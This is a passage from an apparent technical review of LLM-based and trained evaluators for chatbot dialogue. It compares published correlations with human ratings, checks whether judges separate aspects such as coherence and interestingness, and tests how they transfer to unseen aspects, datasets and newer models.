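The figures are turn-level correlations, averaged over naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. These are Zhong and colleagues' names for four of the six qualities that Mehri and Eskenazi had people rate. Mehri and Eskenazi called engagingness "interesting" and groundedness "uses knowledge". The averages leave out the other two qualities, understandability and overall quality.

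This explains why other papers report different numbers for the same evaluators and ratings. Lin and Chen give Spearman correlations of 0.287 for ROUGE-L, 0.325 for BERTScore and 0.423 for USR, all higher than in the table, because they used only the ratings of overall quality. LLM-Eval's 0.583 on those ratings is therefore not comparable with G-Eval's 0.588. LLM-Eval's correlation fell to 0.499 when it used a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 5, although the averages over six datasets were nearly the same for both scales.

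UniEval's figure differs for another reason. Zhong and colleagues report one version trained on all the aspects at once and another trained on them in sequence. The table gives the first version's score, 0.535. The second version, which they used in their later experiments, scored 0.577 on the same four aspects, which closes most of UniEval's apparent gap to G-Eval.

In the G-Eval paper, by contrast, the gap looks far too large. The correlations are labelled Pearson and Spearman in the column headings and text, but Spearman and Kendall in the caption. UniEval's averages are 0.552 and 0.417, and G-Eval's with GPT-4 are 0.575 and 0.588. UniEval's second number is about a quarter below its first on every aspect, which is typical of Kendall's coefficient compared with Spearman's. G-Eval's second number is higher than its first on every aspect, so it is probably Spearman's. If so, a reader who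 compares 0.417 with 0.588 is comparing two different coefficients.

X-Eval, which has 780 million parameters, matched GPT-4 on this test. Its average Spearman correlation is the highest, but only 0.017 above GPT-4's, and GPT-4 is ahead by 0.035 on Pearson correlation. For comparison, a Spearman correlation of 0.60 on 300 responses has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.67.

X-Eval's lead also comes mainly from one aspect:

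| Aspect | G-Eval (GPT-4), Spearman | X-Eval, Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.565 | 0.478 |
| Coherence | 0.605 | 0.622 |
| Engagingness | 0.631 | 0.593 |
| Groundedness | 0.551 | 0.728 |

Without groundedness, GPT-4 would average 0.600 and X-Eval 0.564. Liu, Shen and colleagues suggest that X-Eval does well on groundedness because Flan-T5 had already learned a related task, deciding whether one statement follows from another. Flan-T5's scores before they trained it support this explanation, as it reached 0.436 on groundedness but only 0.051 on naturalness and 0.073 on coherence. A small model can therefore match a much larger one on an aspect that resembles its training without being as good a judge in general.

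GPT-3.5 did nearly as well as GPT-4, and Liu, Iter and colleagues concluded that the Topical-Chat ratings are relatively easy for G-Eval. If they were, we would expect correlations close to the highest that the noise in the human ratings allows. Applying the formulas for this limit to the agreement between Mehri and Eskenazi's raters gives about 0.86 for naturalness and 0.94 for groundedness, with the other two aspects in between. Both models were well below these limits, so GPT-4's greater ability may just not have helped with what G-Eval was still getting wrong.

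It is also unclear how well the evaluators can tell one chatbot response from another, since one model wrote four of the five responses to each context and a person wrote the fifth. On the scale from 1 to 3, people rated the human responses 2.90 for engagingness on average and the model's responses 1.82. If ratings of responses from the same source have a standard deviation of 0.6, an evaluator that recognised the human response and gave the other four identical scores would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.58 with people's ratings of engagingness. G-Eval with GPT-4 reached 0.627 on this aspect, and X-Eval reached 0.449.

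## Whether a judge tells one aspect from another

Dialogue that is good in one respect tends to be good in others, so an evaluator that measured only general quality could produce scores that correlate with human ratings of every aspect. A developer who saw a low interestingness score from it could spend weeks making a chatbot livelier when the problem was incoherence.

### One score for every aspect

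DynaEval gives each conversation a single score, whatever the aspect being judged. In their FED comparison, Liu, Shen and colleagues correlated that score with people's ratings of six aspects: topic depth, likeability, understanding, flexibility, informativeness and inquisitiveness. The Spearman correlations ranged from 0.365 to 0.498 and averaged 0.416. G-Eval with GPT-3.5, which received a definition of each aspect, averaged 0.259.

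*DynaEval* reports slightly lower correlations for the same six aspects, averaging 0.395. It credits the results on likeability, informativeness, inquisitiveness and coherence to how the network represents interaction between speakers. That may be right, but all four correlations were calculated from the same score, which correlated most strongly with overall quality (0.482).

These figures show that the human ratings of different aspects overlap. Across the ten dialogue-level aspects in *DynaEval*, the squared correlations between DynaEval's ranks and the human ratings add up to 1.45. If the aspects were uncorrelated with one another, each square would be a separate share of the variance in DynaEval's ranks, and the sum could not exceed 1.

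Some of the overlap is real, since FED includes conversations between people as well as conversations with a weaker and a stronger chatbot. Some may come from the *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression influences their ratings of separate qualities. A rater who liked the chatbot's first question about baking might also rate it higher for topic depth.

X-Eval deliberately uses the overlap between aspects. Before it scores an aspect, it judges a similar one and adds the result to its prompt. When Liu, Shen and colleagues replaced that result with one based on human ratings, the correlation for engagingness on Topical-Chat rose from 0.593 to 0.703. Using a judgement of a related aspect can improve agreement with people, but makes it harder to know what the score measures.

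### Comparing matching and mismatched aspects

To find out whether a judge separates two aspects, we need its correlations with the wrong aspect as well as the right one. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced a table for this in 1959, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. For dialogue, the traits are the aspects, and the methods are human rating and the LLM judge. Here is the main part of the table for two judges, with invented numbers:

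| Judge's score | People's coherence ratings | People's interestingness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A, coherence | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Judge A, interestingness | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Judge B, coherence | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Judge B, interestingness | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Judge A passes because each of its scores correlates best with the matching human ratings. Judge B fails because its interestingness score correlates better with people's coherence ratings than with their interestingness ratings. Its coherence score also correlates better with people's interestingness ratings than its interestingness score does. A paper that reported only the matching correlations would give 0.60 and 0.55 for both judges.

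The full matrix also includes the correlations between aspects within each method. Suppose people's ratings of the two aspects correlate at 0.50, judge A's scores at 0.45 and judge B's at 0.95. Judge B then gives nearly the same score for both aspects.

Noise in the human ratings can make a good judge appear to confuse aspects. Suppose coherence and interestingness have a true correlation of 0.7, and the reliability of the human ratings is 0.9 for coherence but only 0.3 for interestingness. A perfect judge of interestingness would correlate at √0.3, or 0.55, with the interestingness ratings and at 0.7 × √0.9, or 0.66, with the coherence ratings. Comparing numbers within a column is therefore safer, because the human ratings are the same. Noise also lowers the correlation between people's ratings of different aspects, so a less noisy judge may show a higher correlation between its own ratings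 without confusing the aspects.

Measurement researchers call the ability to separate aspects *discriminant* or *divergent validity*. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) questions whether LLM judges have it, since they often mix up aspects such as fluency and relevance.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, applied the test to G-Eval with GPT-4. They used the SummEval ratings, in which three experts scored summaries from 17 systems on four aspects. The table shows Kendall correlations between system averages:

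| G-Eval's score | Experts' coherence | Experts' consistency | Experts' fluency | Experts' relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Consistency | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Fluency | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Only consistency passes clearly. Relevance passes by 0.01, and G-Eval's fluency score predicts the experts' coherence ratings as well as its coherence score does. Fluency fails because two other scores predict the experts' fluency ratings better than the fluency score does. With 17 systems, though, the gap between 0.75 and 0.60 comes from only about ten of the 136 pairs of systems. System averages also make aspects look more alike than single summaries would, since a strong system tends to be better on every aspect.

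In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in SummEval with different prompts. GPT-3.5's scores for one aspect sometimes correlated better with people's ratings of another, and its written analyses discussed qualities it had not been asked about. GPT-4's scores had a higher average Pearson correlation with people's ratings than GPT-3.5's (0.632 against 0.515), but GPT-4 seemed to confuse the aspects even more. Noise may explain part of this, because each model score was an average of 20 answers and so was probably steadier than the human ratings.

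### Averaging a judge's aspect scores

For dialogue, there is indirect evidence in the 2023 comparison of 30 models by Zhang and colleagues. They tested whether the average of a model's aspect scores predicted overall quality better than the model's own rating of overall quality. How much averaging can help depends on how similar the scores are. If *k* scores have equal spread, each correlates at *c* with overall quality, and each pair correlates at *r*, then

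correlation of the average with overall quality = *c* × √[*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)]

With four scores and *c* = 0.6, the average reaches 0.76 if *r* is 0.5, but only 0.61 if *r* is 0.95. A judge that gives nearly the same score for every aspect therefore gains almost nothing from averaging.

The table gives Pearson correlations with overall quality, averaged over six datasets at each level. Chimera, Baize, WizardLM and Tulu are open models with 13 billion parameters, while PaLM-2 and ChatGPT are larger commercial models.

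| Model | Dialogue level, average of aspects | Dialogue level, asked directly | Turn level, average of aspects | Turn level, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimera | 0.680 | 0.563 | 0.476 | 0.404 |
| Baize | 0.578 | 0.469 | 0.417 | 0.337 |
| WizardLM | 0.598 | 0.632 | 0.408 | 0.314 |
| Tulu | 0.656 | 0.657 | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.693 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.601 |
| ChatGPT | 0.709 | 0.707 | 0.564 | 0.542 |

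Averaging helped Chimera and Baize considerably at both turn and dialogue level, but made little difference to Tulu, PaLM-2 and ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues observed that the last three models gave highly similar scores for different aspects, while Chimera and Baize gave more varied ones, and suggest that this may explain the gains. WizardLM improved at turn level but got worse at dialogue level.

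ChatGPT and PaLM-2 rated all the aspects in one reply, which could have made their scores for different aspects more alike. But Tulu's scores were also similar across aspects, even though it answered a separate yes-or-no question about each. The turn-level results are better evidence than the dialogue-level ones, because people rated overall quality in all six turn-level datasets, while GPT-4 rated it in five of the six dialogue-level datasets.

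Varied scores don't prove that a model separates the aspects. Chimera's four scores could be four noisy measurements of general quality, and averaging would improve those too. The result is more informative about the models that gained little from averaging, since their scores are too similar to reflect much separate judgement of each aspect.

### Changing one quality at a time

Another way to test a judge is to damage one quality of a text and see which scores fall. Hu and colleagues took 1,000 good summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data, and made 18 damaged versions of each. Each kind of damage targeted one aspect. GPT-3.5 then scored the originals and the damaged versions from 1 to 5 on 11 aspects, some of them broader ones that include others. The table shows how far four of its average scores fell:

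| Damage | Grammaticality | Coherence | Informativeness | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.68 |

Spelling mistakes lowered the coherence score almost eight times as much as putting the sentences in the wrong order. A false statement lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points, although a false sentence can be grammatical. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting damage to the aspect being rated, but its scores were also more affected by damage to other aspects.

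More detailed definitions had little effect on which scores fell, and telling the model to consider only the given aspect brought slight, unstable improvements. The pattern was much the same when the prompt contained no definition or aspect name. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models react to grammatical errors and contradictions by default, whatever the prompt asks them to assess. Their tests did not cover chatbot responses or subjective aspects such as interestingness, and the models date from 2023.

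In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (August 2026) proposed a general standard for validity. A valid judge must change its verdict after a minimal edit that alters the quality in question, and must keep the same verdict after an edit that leaves that quality intact. They also showed that agreement with existing labels can prove little, since methods that looked only at surface features of the texts reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

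### Whether people separate the aspects

Human raters may not separate the aspects either, in which case a judge that did would agree with them less. Suppose that coherence and interestingness are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but raters' scores for interestingness are the average of the two. A judge that measured only interestingness would have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with those scores. A judge with the same halo effect as the raters would have a correlation of 1, so choosing judges by their correlation with people would favour the one that confused the aspects.

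The experts in SummEval did blur some aspects. Xiao and colleagues found that the same expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, while different experts' ratings of coherence correlated only slightly higher, at 0.69 to 0.81. G-Eval's difficulty in separating these two aspects may therefore partly reflect one that people share.

This can't account for all of G-Eval's failure to separate aspects. The experts' average ratings of coherence and consistency correlated at only 0.32, while G-Eval's scores with GPT-4 correlated at 0.69. Noise in the experts' ratings is unlikely to explain the difference, since the reliability of their averages was 0.97 or higher. People can also separate aspects when a text has one specific fault. Given detailed definitions, Hu and colleagues' annotators agreed with the intended effects of deliberate damage to a text in 94.4% of cases.

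Recent evidence from student essays is more favourable to LLM judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, defined halo as the correlation that remains between a rater's scores for different aspects after a statistical model has allowed for the overall quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of each aspect. A first comparison suggested more halo in the judges than in trained raters, but it used different essays and aspects for the two groups. When 11 judges scored the same two sets of essays as the raters, on the same aspects, the result reversed:

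| Essay set | Judges, median halo | Judges, range | Two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had more halo than the worse of the two human raters. Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved, because the figures depend heavily on how the statistical model is fitted. When the model included only people, the same raters' halo was between 0.00 and 0.26.

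Scoring each aspect in its own call also helped, reducing the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 for six cheaper judges. This is a reason to avoid prompts that request every rating at once, but separate prompts are not a complete solution, since G-Eval already uses them.

If raters distinguish the aspects as poorly as the judge does, the judge may be a faithful substitute for them. But the first premise is then in doubt, because the human ratings would not measure the aspects they are named after. This matters mainly to developers who want to know what to fix, rather than only which chatbot people prefer overall.

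Researchers could check this on FED, which has five ratings of each conversation for most aspects. They could split the ratings into two groups and build the same table with one group in place of the judge. The table would show how well people separate topic depth from likeability, and therefore how much separation to expect from a judge.

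## Aspects not seen in training

A developer might want to measure a quality that no one has ever asked people to rate, such as whether a baking chatbot gives nervous beginners the right amount of encouragement. The developer can only write a definition, give it to an evaluator and look at the scores. Researchers simulate this situation by testing evaluators on *unseen* aspects, which they left out of the evaluator's training. The results depend heavily on what they count as unseen.

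### What counts as unseen

In the simplest sense, an aspect is unseen if none of the evaluator's training examples asked about it. But other parts of a test can be new as well:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The aspect | An evaluator trained on naturalness scores topic depth |
| The dataset | It scores naturalness on responses from another collection |
| The rating unit | After training on single responses, it scores whole conversations |
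| The task | After training on dialogue, it scores descriptions of restaurants |
| The questions or chatbots | After training on older chatbots, it scores a newer one |

A single test often changes several conditions at once. For example, UniEval was trained to score single responses, so using it to score topic depth in FED's whole conversations changes the aspect, the dataset and the rating unit. If the correlation is low, we can't tell from that test which change is responsible.

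Researchers also have to decide when two aspects are the same. For X-Eval, Liu, Shen and colleagues treat aspects with the same name as different if they belong to different tasks. For example, they trained X-Eval on the naturalness of chatbot responses but count the naturalness of restaurant and hotel descriptions as unseen. They also count the understandability of responses and of conversations as two aspects. Their 13 unseen aspects therefore have only 11 names, one of which, naturalness, also appears among the seen aspects.

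It is harder to say whether interestingness is unseen. Liu, Shen and colleagues count it as unseen, although they trained X-Eval on engagingness. They define engagingness partly as how far a response "maintains or elevates interest", and interestingness partly as how far it "stimulates engagement". Topical-Chat's engagingness ratings are renamed interestingness ratings. However, FED's raters answered separate questions about whether a response was interesting and whether it was engaging, so people may see some difference.

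Comparing an evaluator's scores on two aspects is a better test of whether one of them is new to it than comparing the aspects' names. If its engagingness score predicts people's interestingness ratings as well as its interestingness score does, the evaluator is probably reusing what it learned about engagingness.

OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training text, so nobody outside the company can say whether any published aspect is unseen. FED has been public since 2020, so its ratings may be in that text. Even if they aren't, the text must include many discussions of whether somebody is likeable or inquisitive. For a prompted model, "unseen" can only mean that the researchers supplied no rated examples. A stricter test needs human ratings that are newer than the model.

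### UniEval on aspects it did not learn

Zhong and colleagues trained four versions of UniEval on one aspect each and tested every version on all four aspects of Topical-Chat. The table shows the Spearman correlations with human ratings:

| Trained on | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.547 | 0.458 | 0.528 | 0.266 |
| Coherence | 0.468 | 0.607 | 0.474 | 0.235 |
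| Engagingness | 0.427 | 0.477 | 0.596 | 0.431 |
| Groundedness | 0.153 | 0.117 | 0.318 | 0.511 |

The four versions average 0.565 on their own aspects and 0.363 on the others, though results on the others vary widely. The version trained on naturalness does almost as well on engagingness as on naturalness, while the one trained on groundedness is nearly useless for coherence. Groundedness concerns the use of a supplied fact, which has little to do with whether a response sounds natural. An evaluator can therefore do well on a new aspect because people's ratings of it resemble their ratings of one it was trained on.

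This may also explain UniEval's best-known success with an unseen aspect, understandability. Zhong and colleagues asked the version trained on all four aspects whether each response was understandable, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.468 with human ratings, compared with at most 0.327 for the older evaluator USR. *DecompEval* (2023) introduces an evaluator that breaks a question into smaller ones and needs no evaluation training. The paper reports a higher correlation than UniEval's on understandability, and suggests that UniEval does worse there than on its four trained aspects because it has overfitted to them.

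A later study casts doubt on whether UniEval measured understandability. *The Oracle Has Spoken* (Chen, Babkin and colleagues, 2025) used UniEval to score responses from Pythia, a family of small open models, before and after training on conversations. Across individual responses, its scores for naturalness and understandability had a Pearson correlation of 0.99. Understandability and coherence correlated at only 0.38, so UniEval's scores did not all rise and fall together. UniEval receives the same text for naturalness and understandability, and only the wording of the question differs. It seems to have scored understandability, the unseen aspect, much as it would have scored naturalness.

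In the FED comparison by Liu, Shen and colleagues, UniEval's correlations with human ratings were 0.435 for the interestingness of single responses and 0.381 for their specificity. Both aspects are close to engagingness, since generic responses are usually dull. The correlations were only 0.125 for correctness, 0.082 for understandability and 0.051 for semantic appropriateness (whether a response makes sense in context). UniEval's success with understandability on Topical-Chat did not carry over to FED. On whole conversations, all six of its correlations were between −0.070 and 0.085. Liu, Shen and colleagues suggest that UniEval had overfitted to single responses.

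### How X-Eval works

X-Eval trains a small evaluator on more kinds of question to make it more flexible. Liu, Shen and colleagues built a dataset called AspectInstruct, with 27 aspects and 65 tasks from dialogue, summarization and turning data into sentences. They used 14 aspects and 32 tasks for training, leaving 13 aspects unseen and 33 tasks for testing.

Most of the original datasets contain only numerical ratings. To vary the training, they turned these ratings into four kinds of task:

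- **Scoring:** give a response a score, such as 0 or 1 for relevance.
- **Comparison:** choose the better of two responses to the same conversation.
- **Ranking:** put three candidates in order.
- **Yes or no:** answer a question such as whether the response is relevant.

Each example begins with a description of the task, a definition of the aspect and instructions on what to output. Three annotators wrote definitions for aspects that had none.

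The X-Eval paper gives a total of 55,602 training examples, but its figures for the separate aspects add up to 160,602. The total appears to leave out the yes-or-no examples from UniEval's training data. The paper lists 15,000 of these for each of several aspects, and the difference of 105,000 is exactly seven times that number. The UniEval examples are the only training examples for naturalness, engagingness and groundedness in dialogue, so X-Eval learned these three aspects from artificially damaged text, not from human ratings.

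In the first stage of training, Flan-T5 learns to follow the instructions for all four kinds of task. In the second, it trains on the same tasks, with added sentences that describe the item's ratings on other aspects. For example, if people found a response unnatural, the prompt for engagingness may include "The response is unnatural."

Suppose a user then asks X-Eval how interesting the remark "Bread is a popular food made from flour and water" is. The evaluator works in four steps (the probabilities and the choice of aspect are invented):

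1. Another model, Sentence-T5, turns the definitions of all the aspects into vectors. X-Eval selects the aspect whose vector is most similar to the one for interestingness, say engagingness.
2. It answers a yes-or-no question about engagingness. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.2 and "No" 0.6, the score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25.
3. Because 0.25 is not above 0.5, it adds the sentence "The response is generic and dull" to the prompt.
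4. It answers a yes-or-no question about interestingness with this longer prompt. If "Yes" now has a probability of 0.1 and "No" 0.7, the final score is 0.125.

X-Eval's third step discards information, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same sentence. X-Eval may also rely on its score for a helper aspect that it was not trained to rate.

### Results on FED's unseen aspects

Liu, Shen and colleagues compared X-Eval with other evaluators on six aspects of FED's conversations and five aspects of its single responses. The table gives the average Spearman correlations as printed:

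| Evaluator | Dialogue level | Turn level |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.052 | 0.128 |
| UniEval | 0.030 | 0.215 |
| DynaEval | 0.416 | 0.263 |
| GPTScore (older GPT-3, "d01") | 0.574 | 0.392 |
| GPTScore (newer GPT-3, "d03") | 0.168 | 0.304 |
| G-Eval (GPT-3.5) | 0.259 | 0.335 |
| G-Eval (GPT-4) | 0.573 | 0.455 |
| X-Eval | 0.485 | 0.398 |

Four of these averages don't match the figures for the separate aspects. BARTScore's five turn-level correlations average 0.108, not 0.128, and UniEval's six dialogue-level correlations average 0.007, not 0.030. G-Eval's two dialogue-level averages are off by less than 0.005. The corrections hardly change the ranking, except that G-Eval with GPT-4 now ties with the older GPTScore at the dialogue level.

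X-Eval does clearly better than UniEval, and it beats G-Eval with GPT-3.5 at both levels. It does worse than GPT-4, most clearly at dialogue level. But the dialogue-level correlations are based on only about 125 conversations, so each is uncertain by more than 0.1 in either direction.

The two rows for Fu and colleagues' GPTScore are the most surprising. With the same method, replacing the older version of GPT-3 with the newer one lowers the dialogue-level average from 0.574 to 0.168. For inquisitiveness, the correlation falls from 0.503 to −0.101. Validating GPTScore with the older model therefore did not ensure that it would work as well with the newer one.

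Liu, Shen and colleagues produced the G-Eval figures themselves, by giving OpenAI's models the definitions they had written for AspectInstruct. These definitions may not match what FED's raters had in mind. For example, they define understandability only once, mainly as whether the system understands the user. That suits ratings of whole conversations, but for single responses the raters had to say whether the response itself was understandable, so a judge that followed the definition would be rating something different.

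X-Eval's average is 0.398 on FED's single responses, which is 0.207 lower than on Topical-Chat (0.605), where it had trained on the aspects. The unseen aspects don't explain the whole fall, because the FED ratings are evidently harder to predict. G-Eval has no training on any of the aspects, and its average also falls, by 0.250 with GPT-3.5 and by 0.133 with GPT-4. UniEval's average falls the most, by 0.320, which fits the other evidence that it transfers badly.

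DynaEval never receives the name of an aspect, yet its dialogue-level average is higher than those of four other entries in the table. A fairly high correlation on FED's unseen aspects therefore does not show that an evaluator in the table is using the aspects' definitions. X-Eval scores higher than DynaEval on five of the six dialogue-level aspects, by between 0.020 and 0.223, and the largest of these gaps is better evidence that X-Eval measures something specific to the aspect.

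### How much the training contributes

Liu, Shen and colleagues also tested versions of X-Eval with parts removed:

| Version | Dialogue level | Turn level |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 without evaluation training | 0.395 | 0.247 |
| Trained on yes-or-no questions, without definitions | 0.399 | 0.300 |
| First stage only | 0.445 | 0.342 |
| Full X-Eval | 0.485 | 0.398 |

Without training on AspectInstruct, Flan-T5 already reaches a correlation of 0.395 on whole conversations, so most of X-Eval's dialogue-level correlation does not depend on that training. Training with bare questions adds almost nothing, while training with full instructions adds 0.050. This supports the idea that training a model to follow definitions helps it with new ones. The gains are larger for single responses.

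The averages conceal large changes in both directions:

| Aspect of the conversation | Flan-T5 | First stage only | Full X-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic depth | 0.377 | 0.388 | 0.583 |
| Likeability | 0.387 | 0.324 | 0.436 |
| Understanding | 0.394 | 0.555 | 0.588 |
| Flexibility | 0.424 | 0.384 | 0.324 |
| Informativeness | 0.370 | 0.582 | 0.480 |
| Inquisitiveness | 0.417 | 0.437 | 0.497 |

Before training, Flan-T5's correlations with human ratings are all between 0.370 and 0.424. They would be this similar if the model gave each conversation much the same score for every aspect. Training spreads the correlations out, but the one for flexibility falls at each stage and ends 0.100 below where it started. The second stage also lowers the correlation for informativeness by 0.102.

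Some of this is probably noise. The significance of a change depends on how strongly the two versions' scores correlate, which the paper doesn't report. If that correlation were 0.7, the Williams test would give a *p*-value of about 0.001 for the second-stage gain in topic depth, which is convincing, and about 0.12 for the fall in flexibility over the whole of training, which leaves that fall uncertain. Either way, a developer can't use the average gain to predict the change in a particular new aspect.

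X-Eval's most distinctive step, judging a related aspect, adds very little. On Topical-Chat, it raises the average correlation only from 0.600 to 0.605, and the correlation for coherence falls from 0.641 to 0.622. When Liu, Shen and colleagues replaced X-Eval's own judgements of the related aspect with results based on human ratings, the average rose to 0.664. Random results lowered it to 0.564, so the added sentence stating the result does affect X-Eval's ratings. The gain may be small because X-Eval was trained with mostly reliable information about the related aspect, but in use it relies on its own judgements, which can be wrong.

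The reported upper bound of 0.664 is generous because people's ratings of different aspects overlap. Giving the evaluator the true rating for naturalness also gives it information about how the same people rated engagingness, which accounts for part of the improvement.

The choice of related aspect also matters less than the design suggests. On FED's single responses, the average was 0.398 with the most similar aspect and 0.381 with a randomly chosen one. The version with only the first training stage scored 0.342, so a random choice still gave roughly two-thirds of the gain. The second stage may therefore matter more than choosing the most similar aspect.

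Of the four kinds of task, scoring contributed most to the results on FED. Removing it from the first stage lowered the average from 0.375 to 0.281, whereas removing the yes-or-no questions lowered it only to 0.357, even though X-Eval answers yes-or-no questions in use. Training on one form of question apparently helps with another. A larger base model did not help, at least with lighter training. A version built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 0.427 on FED's conversations and 0.351 on its responses, below the 780-million-parameter version on both.

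### Later judges that accept custom criteria

In *Themis*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a larger model on a wider range of ratings. Themis, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, takes an aspect and a criterion from the user, writes a short analysis and gives a rating. Its training data comes from 58 sets of human ratings across nine tasks. GPT-4 also evaluated each item ten times, and Hu, Lin and colleagues gave priority to items on which its ratings were consistent and close to the human ones. The 67,000 or so examples they kept are probably cleaner as a result, but Themis was trained on fewer cases in which GPT-4 disagreed with people.

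The published Spearman correlations on Topical-Chat are 0.725 for Themis, 0.746 for GPT-4 with a direct prompt, 0.605 for X-Eval and 0.434 for Prometheus. Prometheus is a 13-billion-parameter judge that accepts custom criteria but needs a reference answer. The gap between Themis and X-Eval may be misleading, because Hu, Lin and colleagues seem to have set up the test differently, in a way that produced higher correlations. Their figure for X-Eval is the same as in X-Eval's own paper, but their correlation for BERTScore, a much simpler method, is 0.394, compared with 0.273 in Zhong and colleagues' results. Comparing Themis with GPT-4 is safer because Hu, Lin and colleagues ran GPT-4 themselves.

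Topical-Chat was a new dataset for Themis, but its aspects may not have been new. Hu, Lin and colleagues excluded its ratings from training but kept other ratings of chatbot responses in their collection. They also tested Themis on new tasks, which involved rating long answers to questions and responses to instructions on aspects such as politeness and simple language. Themis averaged 0.545 on these tasks and GPT-4 averaged 0.442. This is encouraging for new aspects in general, but the items were not conversations.

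A judge that accepts any criterion may not score each one separately. In Chen, Babkin and colleagues' study of Pythia, Themis's scores for four aspects of dialogue correlated with one another at between 0.83 and 0.93. GPT-4 scored four other aspects in a single prompt, and those scores correlated at between 0.90 and 0.99. Chen, Babkin and colleagues point out that the aspects may really have improved together as the models learned to converse. Even so, a developer who added a fifth criterion to either judge could easily get the same score as for the existing criteria.

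*FACE* (Joko and Hasibi, 2026) uses human ratings to improve the judge's instructions and leaves the judge itself unchanged. It splits each chatbot response into small statements and pairs them with the user's reaction in the next turn. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scores every statement. A language model then compares the scores with human ratings, criticises the instruction and rewrites it. Six rounds produce a pool of 96 instructions for each aspect. *FACE* keeps the 16 whose scores agree best with human ratings of other conversations, and averages those scores.

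They developed the instructions on conversations between people and tested them on 467 conversations between people and nine recommender systems. The aspects were the same in both, but the chatbots were new. The test ratings are also newer than Llama 3.1, so the model can't have learned them in training. These are the Spearman correlations for the systems built on ReDial, the collection that also supplied the human conversations. All three methods used the same model:

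| Aspect | G-Eval | FACE, initial instruction | FACE, optimized instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a response | 0.471 | 0.462 | 0.550 |
| Interestingness of a response | 0.289 | 0.290 | 0.437 |
| Understanding of the user | 0.444 | 0.574 | 0.635 |
| Arousal of interest in something new | 0.325 | 0.255 | 0.430 |
| Average of all seven aspects | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.530 |

The last two columns show roughly how much a judge loses when it has only a general instruction for an aspect and no human ratings to refine it. The average loss is about 0.11, and it is larger for the two aspects that concern interest. Some of the difference may come from averaging 16 instructions, which reduces random variation. The gain was similar for systems built on a different collection, from 0.447 to 0.538, so the instructions were also useful beyond ReDial.

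Joko and Hasibi also tested five other models, again using human ratings to choose instructions for each from the same pool. Averaged over the two groups of systems, the correlation was 0.695 for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and 0.621 for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion, compared with 0.674 for the original Llama. These figures match those for overall impression in the main results, so they seem to cover only that aspect. It is less certain that instructions for an aspect such as arousal of interest would transfer as well.

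FACE was also tested on a different kind of conversation, using the USR ratings of Topical-Chat and PersonaChat. The only matching aspect was whether a response maintains the context, which FACE scored with instructions written for relevance. Its correlations were 0.506 on Topical-Chat and 0.544 on PersonaChat with the original selection of instructions. They rose to 0.582 and 0.697 with a new selection and a 72-billion-parameter model. The average of these two, 0.639, is practically the same as the 0.638 for G-Eval with GPT-4. On Topical-Chat alone, UniEval, from 2022, still has a higher correlation than FACE, at 0.613.

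Joko and Hasibi overstate what they tested when they describe the method as completely blind to the category of conversation. They used human ratings from PersonaChat to choose the instructions for Topical-Chat, and vice versa. Both datasets contain casual conversation, and the ratings concerned the same aspect. They also changed the model and the selection together, so the improvement could come from the much larger model. The experiment shows that a developer with some ratings of an aspect can adapt old instructions, but it doesn't test an aspect without ratings.

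### New questions and newer models

An evaluator can also fail on an aspect it knows if the questions or the chatbots are new. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this with mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions instead of dialogue. They trained judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. They used three base models with 8 to 24 billion parameters and trained each with three methods.

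One experiment tested the judge models on new answers to questions from training and to questions they had not seen. Nearly all the judges did worse on the unseen questions. The largest judge, based on Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, had the largest drop with each training method.

On the mathematics problems, judges trained on answers from older, weaker models were less accurate in every case when tested on answers from newer, stronger ones. This alone does not prove that the judges were out of date, since a strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot. Comparing them with retrained judges on the same answers is a fairer test. Judges trained on the newer models' answers were consistently more accurate on those answers, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and did about as well on the older answers as judges trained on those. In most cases, updating an old judge with newer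 answers worked nearly as well as training a new one.

The results for newer models are more relevant to dialogue, because developers use evaluators on chatbots that did not exist when the training ratings were collected. New questions may have less effect in dialogue. A judge may have memorised the correct answer to a mathematics problem it saw in training, but a remark such as "my cake sank" has no single correct reply.

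## Comparisons of many models on many datasets

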